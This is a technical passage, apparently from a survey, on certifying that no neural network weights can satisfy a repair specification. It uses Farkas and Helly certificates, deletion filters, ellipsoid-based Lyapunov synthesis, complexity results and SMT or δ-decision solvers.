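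Convexity matters just as much. The previous section described a network with a single weight θ and output |θx − 1|, which had to be at least 0.5. Each input x rules out the weights strictly between 0.5/x and 1.5/x, so the remaining weights do not form a convex set. If Helly's theorem applied, the limits on θ and one well-chosen input would be enough for a proof. But each input rules out only a range whose upper end is three times its lower end, so ruling out all weights from 3 to 10 takes two inputs, and ruling out those from 3 to 1,000 takes six.

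The ACAS Xu property φ2 also fails this condition, even when only the output layer is free. It requires at least one of the other four scores to be as high as the score for "clear of conflict", so each counterexample can be removed in any of four ways. A Farkas proof has to rule out every combination of these, up to 4^k for k counterexamples. A requirement that one particular output be the highest doesn't have this problem, because it is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold.

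### Two classes that no line separates

A version of this result holds for classifiers. Suppose a model with p features must separate two classes of points with a hyperplane. By Kirchberger's theorem, if this is impossible for a finite set of points, it is also impossible for some subset of at most p + 2 of them. The theorem follows from Helly's (*Caratheodory's Theorem in Depth*, 2015). The bound is p + 2 rather than p + 1 because the threshold is one more adjustable weight.

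Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, writes the task of separating two classes as a linear program. The weighted sum of a point's features must be at most w₀ − ε for one class and at least w₀ + ε for the other, where w₀ is the threshold and ε is a small positive constant. If the weights are unbounded, the size of ε does not matter, because scaling up all the weights widens any gap.

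The standard example has the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) in one class and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the other. The constraints are

0 ≤ w₀ − ε, w₁ + w₂ ≤ w₀ − ε, w₂ ≥ w₀ + ε and w₁ ≥ w₀ + ε.

Reversing the signs in the last two inequalities and adding all four with multiplier 1 gives 0 ≤ −4ε. With two features the limit is four points, and this example needs all of them. Geometrically, the average of the points, weighted by these multipliers, is (0.5, 0.5) in both classes, and no line can have the same point on both sides.

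Boetius and colleagues experiment with a digit classifier that passes 80 features to its output layer. If no output layer could separate two of the digits on a collection of images, some subset of at most 82 images would be enough to prove it, however large the collection.

### Which demands conflict

A proof of infeasibility is more useful if it also identifies which requirements conflict. An irreducible infeasible subset is a set of constraints that has no solution but would have one if any single constraint were removed. The three constraints in the table above form such a set.

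The deletion filter, which Chinneck describes, is a simple way to find one. It temporarily drops one constraint at a time and uses the solver to check whether the rest have a solution. If they do, the dropped constraint is essential to the remaining conflict, and the filter puts it back. If they don't, the filter discards the dropped constraint permanently. Suppose a loop on the running example has collected counterexamples at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, and the filter tests the constraints from top to bottom.

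| Dropped constraint | Do the remaining ones have a solution? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A: y(0) ≤ 0.1 | Yes, y = 1.1 − x | Put back |
| B: y(0) ≥ −0.1 | No | Discard |
| C: y(1) ≤ 0.1 | Yes, y = x + 0.1 | Put back |
| D: y(1) ≥ −0.1 | No | Discard |
| E: y(0.4) ≥ 0.5 | No | Discard |
| F: y(0.6) ≥ 0.5 | Yes, y = 0 | Put back |

The result is A, C and F, which conflict because adding them with multipliers 0.4, 0.6 and 1 gives a contradiction. If the tool records where each inequality came from, it can report that no straight line can meet the accuracy requirements at 0 and 1 and the safety requirement at 0.6.

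The order of the tests affects which subset the filter finds. Testing F before E would have produced A, C and E, which is also irreducible, so removing F alone leaves a conflict. Amaldi and colleagues point out that a solution requires deleting at least one constraint from every irreducible infeasible subset. Here, dropping A or C is enough. Dropping the safety requirement means removing both E and F, which come from the same property. An engineer who wants to compare whole requirements can have the filter drop all the inequalities from one property together.

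The right side of the proof also shows how much has to give. For A, C and F, it is −0.4. Lowering the safety threshold has a multiplier of 1, so if the accuracy constraints stay as they are, the threshold has to fall by at least 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1. (Slack variables, which a later section introduces, find such concessions automatically.)

For linear programs, Chinneck reports that the filter usually takes a small fraction of the time needed to detect the infeasibility, because each test differs only slightly from the one before. Solvers can also find an irreducible infeasible subset directly from the multipliers. Gurobi cites a 1990 result by Gleeson and Ryan: if the multipliers are scaled so that the right side of the contradiction is at most −1, the nonzero entries at each corner of the set of possible multipliers identify an irreducible infeasible subset. The subset that Gurobi returns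 need not be the smallest. Amaldi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest one is NP-hard, and so is finding one within any constant factor of its size. This hardly matters for models with few weights, since no irreducible infeasible subset has more than p + 1 members.

The deletion filter depends on a solver that can reliably recognise infeasibility. For nonlinear problems, where solvers can fail to find a solution that exists, Chinneck calls the output a "minimal intractable subsystem", meaning a set of constraints that this solver could not satisfy with these settings. An engineer who runs the filter with gradient descent as the test gets this weaker result, which may still help locate the difficulty.

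### What the learned-index experiment shows about failed repairs

The straight-line models from database indexes, introduced in the first section, fit this theory exactly. Boetius and colleagues built ten indexes, each for a sorted list of 190,000 random integers between 0 and a million. Each index uses a small network to assign every key to one of ten straight lines. The specification for a line has about 19,400 properties. Each property covers the integers between a key's two neighbours and requires every prediction there to be within the error bound (100 or 150 places) of that key's position.

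Each property sets an upper and a lower limit at both ends of the interval. This gives four linear inequalities per property, or roughly 78,000 in total, in two unknowns. Boetius and colleagues gave them to Gurobi as a quadratic program that minimises the squared prediction error. They state that this program is infeasible if and only if the line cannot satisfy its specification. The table gives their success rates and the counts that follow if that statement holds for every model. The success rates include models that needed no repair.

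| Out of 100 models | Error bound 100 | Error bound 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied after Ouroboros | 30 | 77 |
| Satisfied after SpecRepair | 58 | 94 |
| Satisfied after quadratic programming | 72 | 97 |
| Infeasible (inferred) | 28 | 3 |
| Feasible but missed by Ouroboros (inferred) | 42 | 20 |
| Feasible but missed by SpecRepair (inferred) | 14 | 3 |

The last three rows are inferences from the success rates, since Boetius and colleagues do not list the infeasible models. The inferences assume that none of the exact method's failures came from rounding, the small safety margin or the one-hour time limit. The time limit seems unlikely to have mattered with only two unknowns. Rounding is harder to rule out, because the safety margin was meant to reduce floating-point problems.

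Certificates of infeasibility would settle the matter, and by Helly's theorem each would need at most three inequalities. In this experiment, they would have the same form as the proof for the running example. For any three keys, if the true position of the middle key is more than 200 places above or below the straight line through the true positions of the outer two, no model can be within 100 places of all three. Anyone with the sorted list could check this with a calculator.

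The misses have different likely causes. Ouroboros refits the line by least squares, which minimises the average squared error, so the refitted line can still be too far off at a few keys even when another line with a larger average error would satisfy every property. SpecRepair used gradient descent with a learning rate of 10⁻¹³ for 150 iterations. The keys run up to a million and, given such a small learning rate, probably entered the model unscaled. If so, the slope could change but the intercept could hardly move. For keys far from zero, changing only the slope moves the line up or down almost evenly, so SpecRepair was probably searching a much smaller set of lines than the specification allowed.

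The strength of a failed repair as evidence of infeasibility therefore depends on both the tool and the specification. At the tighter bound, two thirds of SpecRepair's failures were on infeasible models, compared with 40% of Ouroboros's. At the looser bound, these shares were half for SpecRepair and about 13% for Ouroboros.

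## Repair loops that end with a proof that nothing fits

Even with an exact removal step, the repair loop may need an enormous number of rounds to reach a conflict, or may never reach one. Control theorists have built loops that choose each candidate so that its failure rules out many others. These loops always stop, either with a solution or with a proof that none exists, up to a stated tolerance.

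These loops search for Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns every state of a system a number that is zero at the rest state and positive everywhere else. If this number decreases along every path the system can follow, that proves the system is stable and returns to rest. The engineer chooses a template, such as all quadratic functions of the state, and the loop searches for the coefficients. The template corresponds to the architecture and the coefficients to the weights. A counterexample is a state where the candidate is not positive or does not decrease.

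### Testing the centre of the remaining candidates

*Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) uses templates of the form V(x) = c₁g₁(x) + … + cᵣgᵣ(x), where the functions g are fixed and the loop chooses the coefficients c. V is linear in c, just as a last layer on fixed features is linear in its weights. The systems have a control input, and at each state V only has to decrease under some permitted input. Each counterexample could therefore be fixed in many ways, as with φ2, and the remaining candidates would not form a convex set. To avoid this, the method uses a "demonstrator", an existing controller that performs well in simulation but is slow and comes without a proof. At each counterexample x, the demonstrator supplies an input u, and the loop requires V to be positive at x and to decrease under u. Both requirements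 are linear inequalities in c.

The loop works as follows.

1. At the start, the candidates are all coefficient vectors in a box, with each coefficient between −Δ and Δ.
2. The learner finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set of remaining candidates, which is a polytope. If the ellipsoid has less volume than a ball of radius δ, the loop stops with a negative answer. Otherwise the learner proposes the ellipsoid's centre.
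3. The verifier checks the proposed function. If it is valid, the loop stops with a solution.
4. If it is not, the counterexample adds inequalities that the centre violates. The loop discards all candidates that violate them and returns to step 2.

A candidate near the edge of the polytope might take only a sliver of it away when it fails, but a cut that removes the centre always removes a large part. According to the theorems that Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan use, each round leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the polytope's volume and at most 8/9 of the ellipsoid's. (The factor 1 − 1/r is too small for r = 1 and r = 2: a cut through the middle of an interval can leave half of it, and a cut through the centre of a triangle can leave 5/9. The better of their two bounds does not depend on it.)

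That bound follows from comparing volumes. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius Δ, and the loop stops when the ellipsoid has less volume than a ball of radius δ, so the volume has to shrink by a factor of (Δ/δ)^r in total. At 8/9 per round, this takes at most

r · ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8)

rounds, which grows in proportion to r. The polytope's volume gives a bound that grows with r², and computing that volume is itself very hard, which is another reason to track the ellipsoid. With the values in their experiments, Δ = 100 and δ = 0.001, the bound is about 98 rounds per coefficient. For the 255 output-layer weights of an ACAS Xu network it would be about 25,000, a tiny fraction of the general round bound for the same layer.

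The verifier also doesn't have to be optimal. On the earlier model θ − x with |θ| ≤ 0.5, an early-exit verifier could keep the loop running forever, but if the loop always proposes the midpoint of the remaining interval, every counterexample removes at least the lower half. After six rounds, at most 1/64 of the original interval is left. That is too short to contain a value of θ with 0.01 to spare on each side, so the loop stops whichever counterexamples the verifier has returned.

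Optimal counterexamples reduce the number of rounds but increase the total time. On a problem with two bicycle-like robots, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan found that using the largest violations instead of arbitrary counterexamples cut the rounds from 81 to 66 but raised the time from 46 to 133 minutes. The choice of centre mattered more, since the same problem took 759 rounds when they proposed the centre of the largest ball instead of the largest ellipsoid.

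### What the negative answer rules out

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan call a coefficient vector δ-robust if every vector within distance δ of it also satisfies the conditions. A negative answer proves that no δ-robust vector in the box satisfies the conditions with the demonstrator's inputs. Solutions that fail when the coefficients change slightly may still exist.

The straight-line running example illustrates the gap. Lowering the safety threshold to 0.1 leaves exactly one solution, the constant line y = 0.1. Any change that lowers this line breaks the property, so the loop reports that nothing fits, however small δ is. With a threshold of 0.09, the permitted pairs of end values form a small region that can hold a disc of radius 0.0058. A loop that works with these end values must find a line if δ is 0.005, but may report that nothing fits if δ is 0.01.

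The tolerance δ is easier to interpret in terms of the network's outputs. Suppose, as in the general round bound, that the margins are L-Lipschitz in the weights. Then a setting is δ-robust if it satisfies every constraint with a margin of Lδ and lies at least δ inside the weight bounds. The negative answer therefore rules out every such setting. If an engineer would accept only repairs with these margins, no acceptable repair exists.

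A more serious problem is that the loop can give a negative answer when a solution exists. In Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's experiments, this happened at first on all eight control problems, and they found the quadratic solutions by making the verifier more precise. The table shows six of the problems, with the less precise verifier on the left.

| Problem | State variables | Negative answer after | Solution found after |
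|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating arm | 4 | 118 rounds, 14 min | 76 rounds, 8 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 85 rounds, 27 min | 69 rounds, 25 min |
| Bicycle robot | 4 | 32 rounds, 2 min | 25 rounds, 1 min |
| Two bicycle robots | 8 | 225 rounds, 90 min | 81 rounds, 46 min |
| Ducted fan, forward flight | 4 | 77 rounds, 18 min | 64 rounds, 10 min |
| Ducted fan, hovering | 6 | 147 rounds, 40 min | 124 rounds, 47 min |

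A quadratic function of four variables has ten coefficients, which gives a bound of about 980 rounds, and both outcomes came much sooner than that.

The false negatives arise because the verifier saves time by solving a relaxed problem, which treats products of the state variables as partly independent of each other. This verifier never accepts an invalid function, but it can reject a valid one and return a set of products that no real state produces. The loop then discards good coefficients because they fail at this artificial state. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan prove a version of their theorem for this case, in which a negative answer rules out only functions that also pass at such artificial states.

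Network repair can avoid this error. If an input belongs to the input set, the constraint at that input is part of the specification, even if the current network already satisfies it. A false alarm can therefore waste a round but can't lead to a false proof, as long as the loop collects only inputs from that set.

In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) check each candidate exactly, using a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for whether each of the controller's neurons is on. They prove that their loop finds a Lyapunov function in finitely many rounds if the set of solutions is full-dimensional, which again excludes solutions with no room around them. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) extends the approach to systems that include ReLU networks.

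The negative answer also applies only to the demonstrator's inputs. For comparison, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan collected constraints at random states instead of counterexamples. In all ten trials on the fan in forward flight, the resulting constraints had no solution, so no quadratic function decreases everywhere under the demonstrator's inputs. The counterexample loop still found a valid quadratic function after four demonstrations. That function had to agree with the demonstrator only at those four states and could rely on other inputs elsewhere.

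### Functions with a fixed number of pieces

Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, search a template that is closer to a small neural network. Their functions have the form

V(x) = max(c₁ · x, …, cₘ · x),

which is a one-layer network that outputs the largest of m linear functions, or pieces. The systems switch between several linear rules of motion depending on the state. Deciding whether a valid function with m pieces exists is NP-hard, even for m = 2.

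Counterexamples are difficult to handle because each has several remedies. The verifier returns a state x and a piece i that is the largest at x but is not positive or does not decrease there. Either piece i must become positive and decrease at x, or one of the other m − 1 pieces must exceed it there, so that piece i no longer determines V at x. Each of these m remedies is a set of linear inequalities, but together they do not describe a convex set.

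The algorithm therefore builds a tree. Each node has a list of constraints, and a linear program searches for coefficients that satisfy them. When a candidate fails, the node gets m children, one for each remedy. If a child's constraints conflict, the algorithm closes that branch. Any valid function satisfies at least one remedy for every counterexample, so it always satisfies the constraints of some open branch. If every branch closes, the algorithm returns "No Lyapunov Found", which proves that no function with m pieces satisfies the conditions.

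In this form the search may never end. Berger and Sankaranarayanan make it finite by proposing, at each node, the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set, and by closing any branch whose remaining set contains no ball of radius ε. The set's volume then shrinks along every branch, which limits the depth of the tree. A negative answer now proves only that no ε-robust function exists, meaning one that stays valid when its coefficient vector moves by up to ε.

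The guarantee on running time is poor. With m pieces and d state variables, there are md coefficients, and the bound on the number of steps is on the order of m^(m²d² log(1/ε)). For four pieces, two state variables and ε = 0.01, the formula limits the search tree to a depth of 275, which allows about 10^166 nodes.

The two reported examples, both two-dimensional, were much easier. For a system with four modes and no polynomial Lyapunov function, the algorithm found a Lyapunov function with four pieces. For a system with two modes, it found one with eight pieces in about 60 seconds on a laptop. For speed, this second run used the centre of the largest ball, for which the guarantees are weaker. Both searches succeeded, which takes only one good branch. A negative answer requires closing every branch, so these runs don't indicate how long one would take.

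### Removing the limit on the number of pieces

In a follow-up, *Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems* (2022), Berger and Sankaranarayanan give every collected state its own piece. The algorithm no longer has to choose which piece handles which state, so it needs no tree and solves a single convex problem in each round.

The number of pieces can grow, so the user limits the search by setting a maximum eccentricity, which measures how elongated the function's level sets are, and two minimum robustness values, which determine how much the system may change before the proof of stability fails. The learner enforces these limits at the collected states, while the verifier checks only the ordinary Lyapunov conditions. Because the learner's conditions are stricter, a candidate that meets them at the collected states also passes the verifier's check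 at nearby states. Every new counterexample therefore lies at least a fixed distance from all earlier ones in some mode of the system. This limits the number of rounds to a bound that depends on the dimension of the state, not on the number of pieces.

If the learner's problem has no solution, the algorithm returns "FAIL", which proves that no function with any number of pieces meets the user's limits. Berger and Sankaranarayanan tested both outcomes on a family of stable systems with four to nine dimensions. In all 18 comparisons, the algorithm returned "FAIL" under stricter robustness limits and found a solution under looser ones, and it always returned "FAIL" sooner. In the hardest case, with nine dimensions, it returned "FAIL" after 54 rounds and 25 seconds, while the search with looser limits took 207 seconds and produced a function with 149 pieces. Each of these systems is known to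 have a valid function with only twice as many pieces as dimensions, so the failures were due to the stricter robustness limits.

The same thing happens on a standard benchmark, a two-dimensional system with an uncertain parameter that varies between 0 and α. For α = 6, the algorithm found a function with 300 pieces in about five minutes. For α = 6.87, it proved that no function meets the same limits, although other researchers had already published a valid function with 9,694 vertices.

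### Enlarging the template after a negative answer

After a negative answer, the user can relax the limits or enlarge the template. In *Counter-example guided inductive synthesis of control Lyapunov functions for uncertain systems*, Masti, Fabiani and colleagues (2023) present a loop that, in finitely many rounds, either finds a quadratic function with a linear controller or declares infeasibility for the chosen bounds. If the loop declares infeasibility, they suggest restarting with looser bounds. With polynomial templates, one can raise the degree until a solution appears, but Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan warn that this can take too much computation to be practical.

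A natural way to enlarge a piecewise linear template is to split the regions on which the function is linear. *Replacing K-infinity Function with Leaky ReLU in Barrier Function Design* (2025) defines such a refinement as a partition in which every new region lies inside an old one. Any function available before the split is still available afterwards, so refinement cannot lose a solution. The old counterexamples remain useful because the larger template must handle those states too. But the infeasibility proof covers only the smaller template, and the search has to start again with more coefficients.

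Much recent work uses neural networks as templates and trains them by gradient descent. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) justifies this choice by the universal approximation theorem, by which neural networks can represent any continuous function, though not necessarily at a given size. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual loop as an interaction between "an imprecise Learner and a formal Verifier". In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025), for example, the loop stops only when the verifier finds no more counterexamples. Like gradient-based repair, such a loop can't prove that its network is too small, so enlarging the network after a failure relies on a guess that size was the problem.

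### What carries over to network repair

The ellipsoid method applies directly to the last layer of a network if the weights are bounded and the property sets linear limits on the outputs. No demonstrator is necessary, and the accuracy constraints become part of the initial polytope. If some of these constraints fix an output exactly, the polytope has no volume, so the loop would stop at once and report that no weights fit. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan have the same problem with the condition V(0) = 0 and solve it by first using the equations to eliminate coefficients.

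The method does not take J into account, so its solution satisfies the constraints but may perform worse than necessary. If J is convex, one remedy is to add an upper limit on J as a constraint. Running time is a larger concern. If each verifier run takes a minute, the 25,000 rounds allowed for an ACAS Xu output layer would take 17 days, though the control experiments suggest that the actual number of rounds would be much lower.

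For φ2, which allows four remedies per counterexample, a repair tool could imitate the demonstrator by choosing the remedy with a fixed rule, such as raising whichever of the other four scores is highest in the original network. The constraints would then be linear, but an infeasible result would rule out only repairs that follow this rule. Ruling out all repairs would require the tree, with four children per counterexample.

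The tree search also suits small networks that output the maximum of m lines, as the running example shows. Suppose the verifier returns x = 0.5, where the output must be at least 0.5. At least one of the m lines must reach 0.5 there, so the search creates one branch for each line. But the accuracy constraints keep every line at or below 0.1 at both ends, so the Farkas multipliers for a single straight line close each branch. Together, these m short certificates prove, without any tolerance, that no maximum of m lines works. A minimum of two lines can work, such as the minimum of x + 0.1 and 1.1 − x.

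With ReLU layers, each branch corresponds to a pattern of which neurons are on at each counterexample. If only one hidden layer is free and everything after it is linear, the constraints are linear once this pattern is fixed. A layer of 50 neurons has up to 2^50 (about 10^15) patterns for a single counterexample, and each further counterexample can multiply that number by up to 2^50.

When several layers are free, even fixing the activation pattern does not guarantee that the permitted weights form a convex set, because the weights of different layers multiply each other. Suppose a hidden neuron stays on, with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, and a constraint requires vw ≥ 1. The settings v = w = 1 and v = w = −1 both satisfy it, but their midpoint, v = w = 0, does not. A failed candidate can therefore lie between two groups of solutions, and any straight cut that removes it may also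 remove a solution. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan note that their framework can accommodate neural networks, but candidates take more computation to find and the convergence guarantees are weaker. Proofs for fully trainable networks require other tools, such as the δ-decision procedures in the next section.

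## Proving infeasibility when every weight is free

Once repair may change several layers, Farkas' lemma no longer applies, because weights in different layers multiply each other. Take a network with one hidden ReLU:

y(x) = v · max(0, wx + b) + c.

When the ReLU is on, the output is vwx + vb + c. Requiring y(0.5) ≥ 0.5 gives 0.5vw + vb + c ≥ 0.5, a polynomial inequality in the four weights. Each further layer adds a factor. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers and an output layer, so a single term can be a product of seven weights.

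### Removing the products by rescaling

For one hidden layer and one output, there is a way around this. A positive factor can move inside a ReLU, since v · max(0, z) = max(0, vz) when v > 0. The incoming weights can therefore absorb the size of v, which leaves only its sign:

y(x) = ± max(0, ax + d) + c.

Once we fix the sign and decide at which inputs the ReLU is on, the constraints at a finite list of inputs are linear in a, d and c. This is enough to prove that one hidden ReLU cannot solve the running example, even with every weight free. The proof needs only the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1. Because ax + d is a straight line, the ReLU can be on at none of them, at all of them, at 0 alone, at 1 alone, at 0 and 0.5, or at 0.5 and 1. Two signs and six patterns make 12 linear programs, none of which has a solution:

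- With a plus sign, y is convex, so y(0.5) is at most the average of y(0) and y(1), which is at most 0.1.
- With a minus sign and the ReLU off at 0 or at 1, the output at that end is c. The accuracy constraint keeps c at or below 0.1, and y never exceeds c.
- With a minus sign and the ReLU on at both ends, it is also on between them. The output is then a straight line, which the Farkas multipliers already rule out.

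The certificate consists of 12 small Farkas proofs. The number of cases grows rapidly with network size. In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) estimate the running time of this kind of search as about 2^m · n^(dm) for m hidden ReLUs, d inputs and n examples. For ten ReLUs, five inputs and 1,000 examples, this is about 10^153.

The number of examples matters less if the network is small and fixed in size. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) gives an exact training algorithm for fixed-size ReLU networks in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other neuron. The algorithm handles several layers and several outputs, and it runs in time polynomial in the size of the data. Whether such an algorithm exists for every fixed-size ReLU network is an open question.

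They also show how to convert any fixed-size architecture into one of the same depth that can compute everything the original can and that their algorithm can train. This gives a one-sided test for infeasibility. The algorithm finds the smallest possible total squared error. If n outputs may each differ from their targets by at most τ, an acceptable network has a total squared error of at most nτ². If the minimum for the converted architecture is above nτ², the original cannot meet the constraints. A minimum at or below nτ² does not show whether the original can meet them, because the converted architecture may compute functions that the original cannot.

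### Fitting a finite list of points

Rescaling stops working when a hidden ReLU feeds two outputs, because the incoming weights can absorb the size of only one of its two outgoing weights. The other outgoing weight still multiplies unknown quantities.

Letting every weight vary changes how hard the problem is. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) considers whether a network with one hidden layer has any weights that fit a given list of points exactly. With one output, this question is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The paper proves that with two outputs the question is complete for a class called ∃ℝ, the "existential theory of the reals". The typical problem in ∃ℝ is to decide whether a system of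 polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most researchers believe that it is strictly larger.

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow had already proved this in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) for networks with one hidden layer and three outputs, but they chose the connections between neurons to make training difficult. The proof by Bertschinger and colleagues needs only fully connected layers, two inputs and two outputs. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a 1992 result by Zhang had already established that the general problem is ∃ℝ-complete when some of the weights are prescribed in advance.

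These results apply to the removal step, because accuracy constraints that fix the outputs at listed points form a fitting problem. They also imply that if every infeasible fitting problem had a short certificate that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have such certificates. Few researchers expect this. The argument needs only NP-hardness, so it also covers networks with one output. It concerns the worst case, so individual problems can still have short certificates, as the running example does.

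### Irrational weights and stored precision

Some fitting problems have a solution in real numbers but none in fractions. The simplest illustration is a network that uses one stored weight θ in both layers:

y(x) = θ · max(0, θx), with the requirement y(1) = 2.

A positive θ has to satisfy θ² = 2, and any other θ gives an output of zero. The only solution is √2, which is irrational. Floating-point numbers are rational, so no stored weight meets the requirement exactly.

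Bertschinger and colleagues prove that this can happen without shared weights. For every algebraic number, meaning a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, they construct a list of points with rational coordinates that a network can fit exactly only if its weights involve that number. Even with arbitrary-precision arithmetic, a solver would not find an exact fit in such a case unless it worked with the roots symbolically.

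A tolerance usually removes the difficulty if it is wide enough for the precision of the weights. Suppose the requirement is |y(1) − 2| ≤ 0.01. If the hardware stores weights in steps of 0.01, the nearest candidates are 1.41 and 1.42, whose squares are 1.9881 and 2.0164, and both fail. With steps of 0.001, the weight 1.414 works. In general, if some weights satisfy every constraint with room to spare, a sufficiently fine grid contains a solution.

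The problem's difficulty is unknown when small errors are acceptable. Abrahamsen and colleagues leave this question open for approximate training, and Bertschinger and colleagues think a tolerance might bring the problem back into NP but know of no proof. The ∃ℝ results are therefore weaker evidence about specifications with tolerances than about exact ones.

### From listed points to every input

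Full repair also has to deal with inputs that nobody has listed. Let Θ be the set of permitted weights that meet the accuracy constraints. A repair exists if

there is a θ in Θ such that, for every x in X, g(θ, x) ≥ 0.

The specification is infeasible if

for every θ in Θ, there is an x in X such that g(θ, x) < 0.

The counterexample x may be different for each θ.

Wurm places the question of whether a network can be repaired by changing at most k weights in two complexity classes. Every weight is free to change when k equals the total number of weights, and the question reduces to ordinary verification when k is zero.

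If each weight must come from a finite list of values, repair lies in Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some short object passes every test in a large set. Here the object is the list of changed weights, and the tests are the inputs. If the weights can be any real numbers that satisfy given linear inequalities, repair lies in ∃∀ℝ. This class contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a polynomial condition for all values of other real numbers.

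Both results are upper bounds, so they show that repair is no harder than the hardest problems in these classes, but not that it is as hard. Wurm conjectures that it is complete for its class in both cases. If he is right about the case of finitely many values, infeasible repairs have no short certificates in general, even if the checker can call a network verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

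Another of Wurm's theorems gives a lower bound for real weights. It concerns hardware faults, specifically the problem of deciding whether weights within given intervals can produce a forbidden output. In the instances he constructs, the network has one input, fixed at 1, and an output is forbidden if it satisfies certain linear equations. With a single possible input, "for some input" and "for every input" mean the same thing, so each instance is also a repair problem with an unlimited budget. Repair with real weights is therefore at least as hard as every problem in ∃ℝ.

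This remains true when the intervals are very narrow and when every activation is the identity, because the products of weights are enough to make the problem hard. However, the construction relies on some stored weights appearing in two places, as in convolutional layers. The complexity of the fault problem with independent intervals and no shared weights is open.

### Asking a solver for the weights

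SMT solvers decide whether a formula that combines logic with arithmetic can be true. In *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, Cohen and Stricman (2022) used the solver Z3 to check directly whether certain weights have new values that give every input in a region the right class. An answer of "unsat" proves that no such values exist.

Z3 handles products of unknown real numbers with a method whose running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Cohen and Stricman therefore used small networks, freed only one or two weights in most trials, and stopped each trial after 600 seconds. One network has 22 weights, and the other, called Blobs, has 162. To preserve accuracy, they required the network to classify a minimum number of training points correctly. The table gives their results for the first robustness property of each network.

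| Network and free weights | Points that must be correct | Repair found | Proved infeasible | Timed out | Total solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 weights, one free | 1 of 1,562 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 2 minutes |
| 22 weights, one free | 1,500 of 1,562 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 1 minute |
| 22 weights, two free | 1 of 1,562 | 156 | 61 | 14 | 2.5 hours |
| 22 weights, two free | 1,500 of 1,562 | 18 | 51 | 5 | 2.6 hours |
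| Blobs, one free | 1 of 6,000 | 48 | 44 | 15 | 5.3 hours |

(In the fourth row, the experiment skipped pairs that had already failed with a lower accuracy requirement.)

The second row is a complete result for a small parameter set, showing that no change to any single weight can both satisfy the property and classify 1,500 points correctly. Changing two weights can do both, in at least 18 ways. Under the weaker accuracy requirement, nine weights suffice on their own, and 153 of the 231 pairs contain at least one of them. Z3 found repairs for 156 pairs, so at least three pairs succeed even though neither weight suffices alone.

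An "unsat" result for a set of free weights rules out its subsets, but not larger sets that contain it. The greedy search that Cohen and Stricman propose nevertheless discards every combination containing weights that have already returned "unsat". With 1,500 points required, it would discard all 231 pairs of weights after the single-weight trials, including the 18 pairs that work.

Cohen and Stricman also ran a gradient-based repair loop with every weight free. It took a few tens of seconds at most, and its repairs were 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the best solver-based ones. The loop is usually the better choice for finding a repair. The solver is worth using when the engineer needs to show that no repair exists and can limit the repair to a few weights.

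### Solvers with a numerical tolerance

Exact solvers struggle with polynomials of high degree, and if the activations are sigmoids the exact question may not even be decidable. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, proposed a weaker guarantee that numerical methods can provide. The user chooses a tolerance δ > 0 and gives every variable a bounded range. The solver then returns one of two answers:

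- "unsat" means that the original formula has no solution;
- "δ-sat" means that the formula has a solution if every inequality may be violated by up to δ.

If both statements are true, the solver may return either. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extended this approach to formulas of the form "there exist weights such that for all inputs".

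For repair, "unsat" proves infeasibility within the chosen weight bounds. The tolerance affects only the positive answer, "δ-sat", which guarantees that some weights satisfy g(θ, x) ≥ −δ for every x. In the ellipsoid method of the previous section, the tolerance affects the negative answer. An engineer who needs a repair that satisfies the property exactly can ask the solver for g(θ, x) ≥ δ. A "δ-sat" answer then guarantees weights with g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x, but "unsat" rules out only repairs with a margin of at least δ.

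In the running example with one hidden ReLU, no weights satisfy the constraints, and the best compromise is the constant output 0.3, which violates them by 0.2. The solver must return "unsat" with δ = 0.1, but it may return "δ-sat" with δ = 0.25 because the constant output is then within the tolerance.

Kong and colleagues' procedure resembles the repair loop, but it works with boxes rather than single settings of the weights. A box gives each weight an interval of possible values.

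1. The solver looks for an input at which some weights in the box violate the property.
2. It shrinks the box by removing weights that fail at this input, and repeats the first step while the box keeps shrinking.
3. If the box is empty, the solver discards it. If the box is small enough, the solver returns "δ-sat". Otherwise it cuts the box in half and treats each half separately.
4. If no boxes remain, it returns "unsat".

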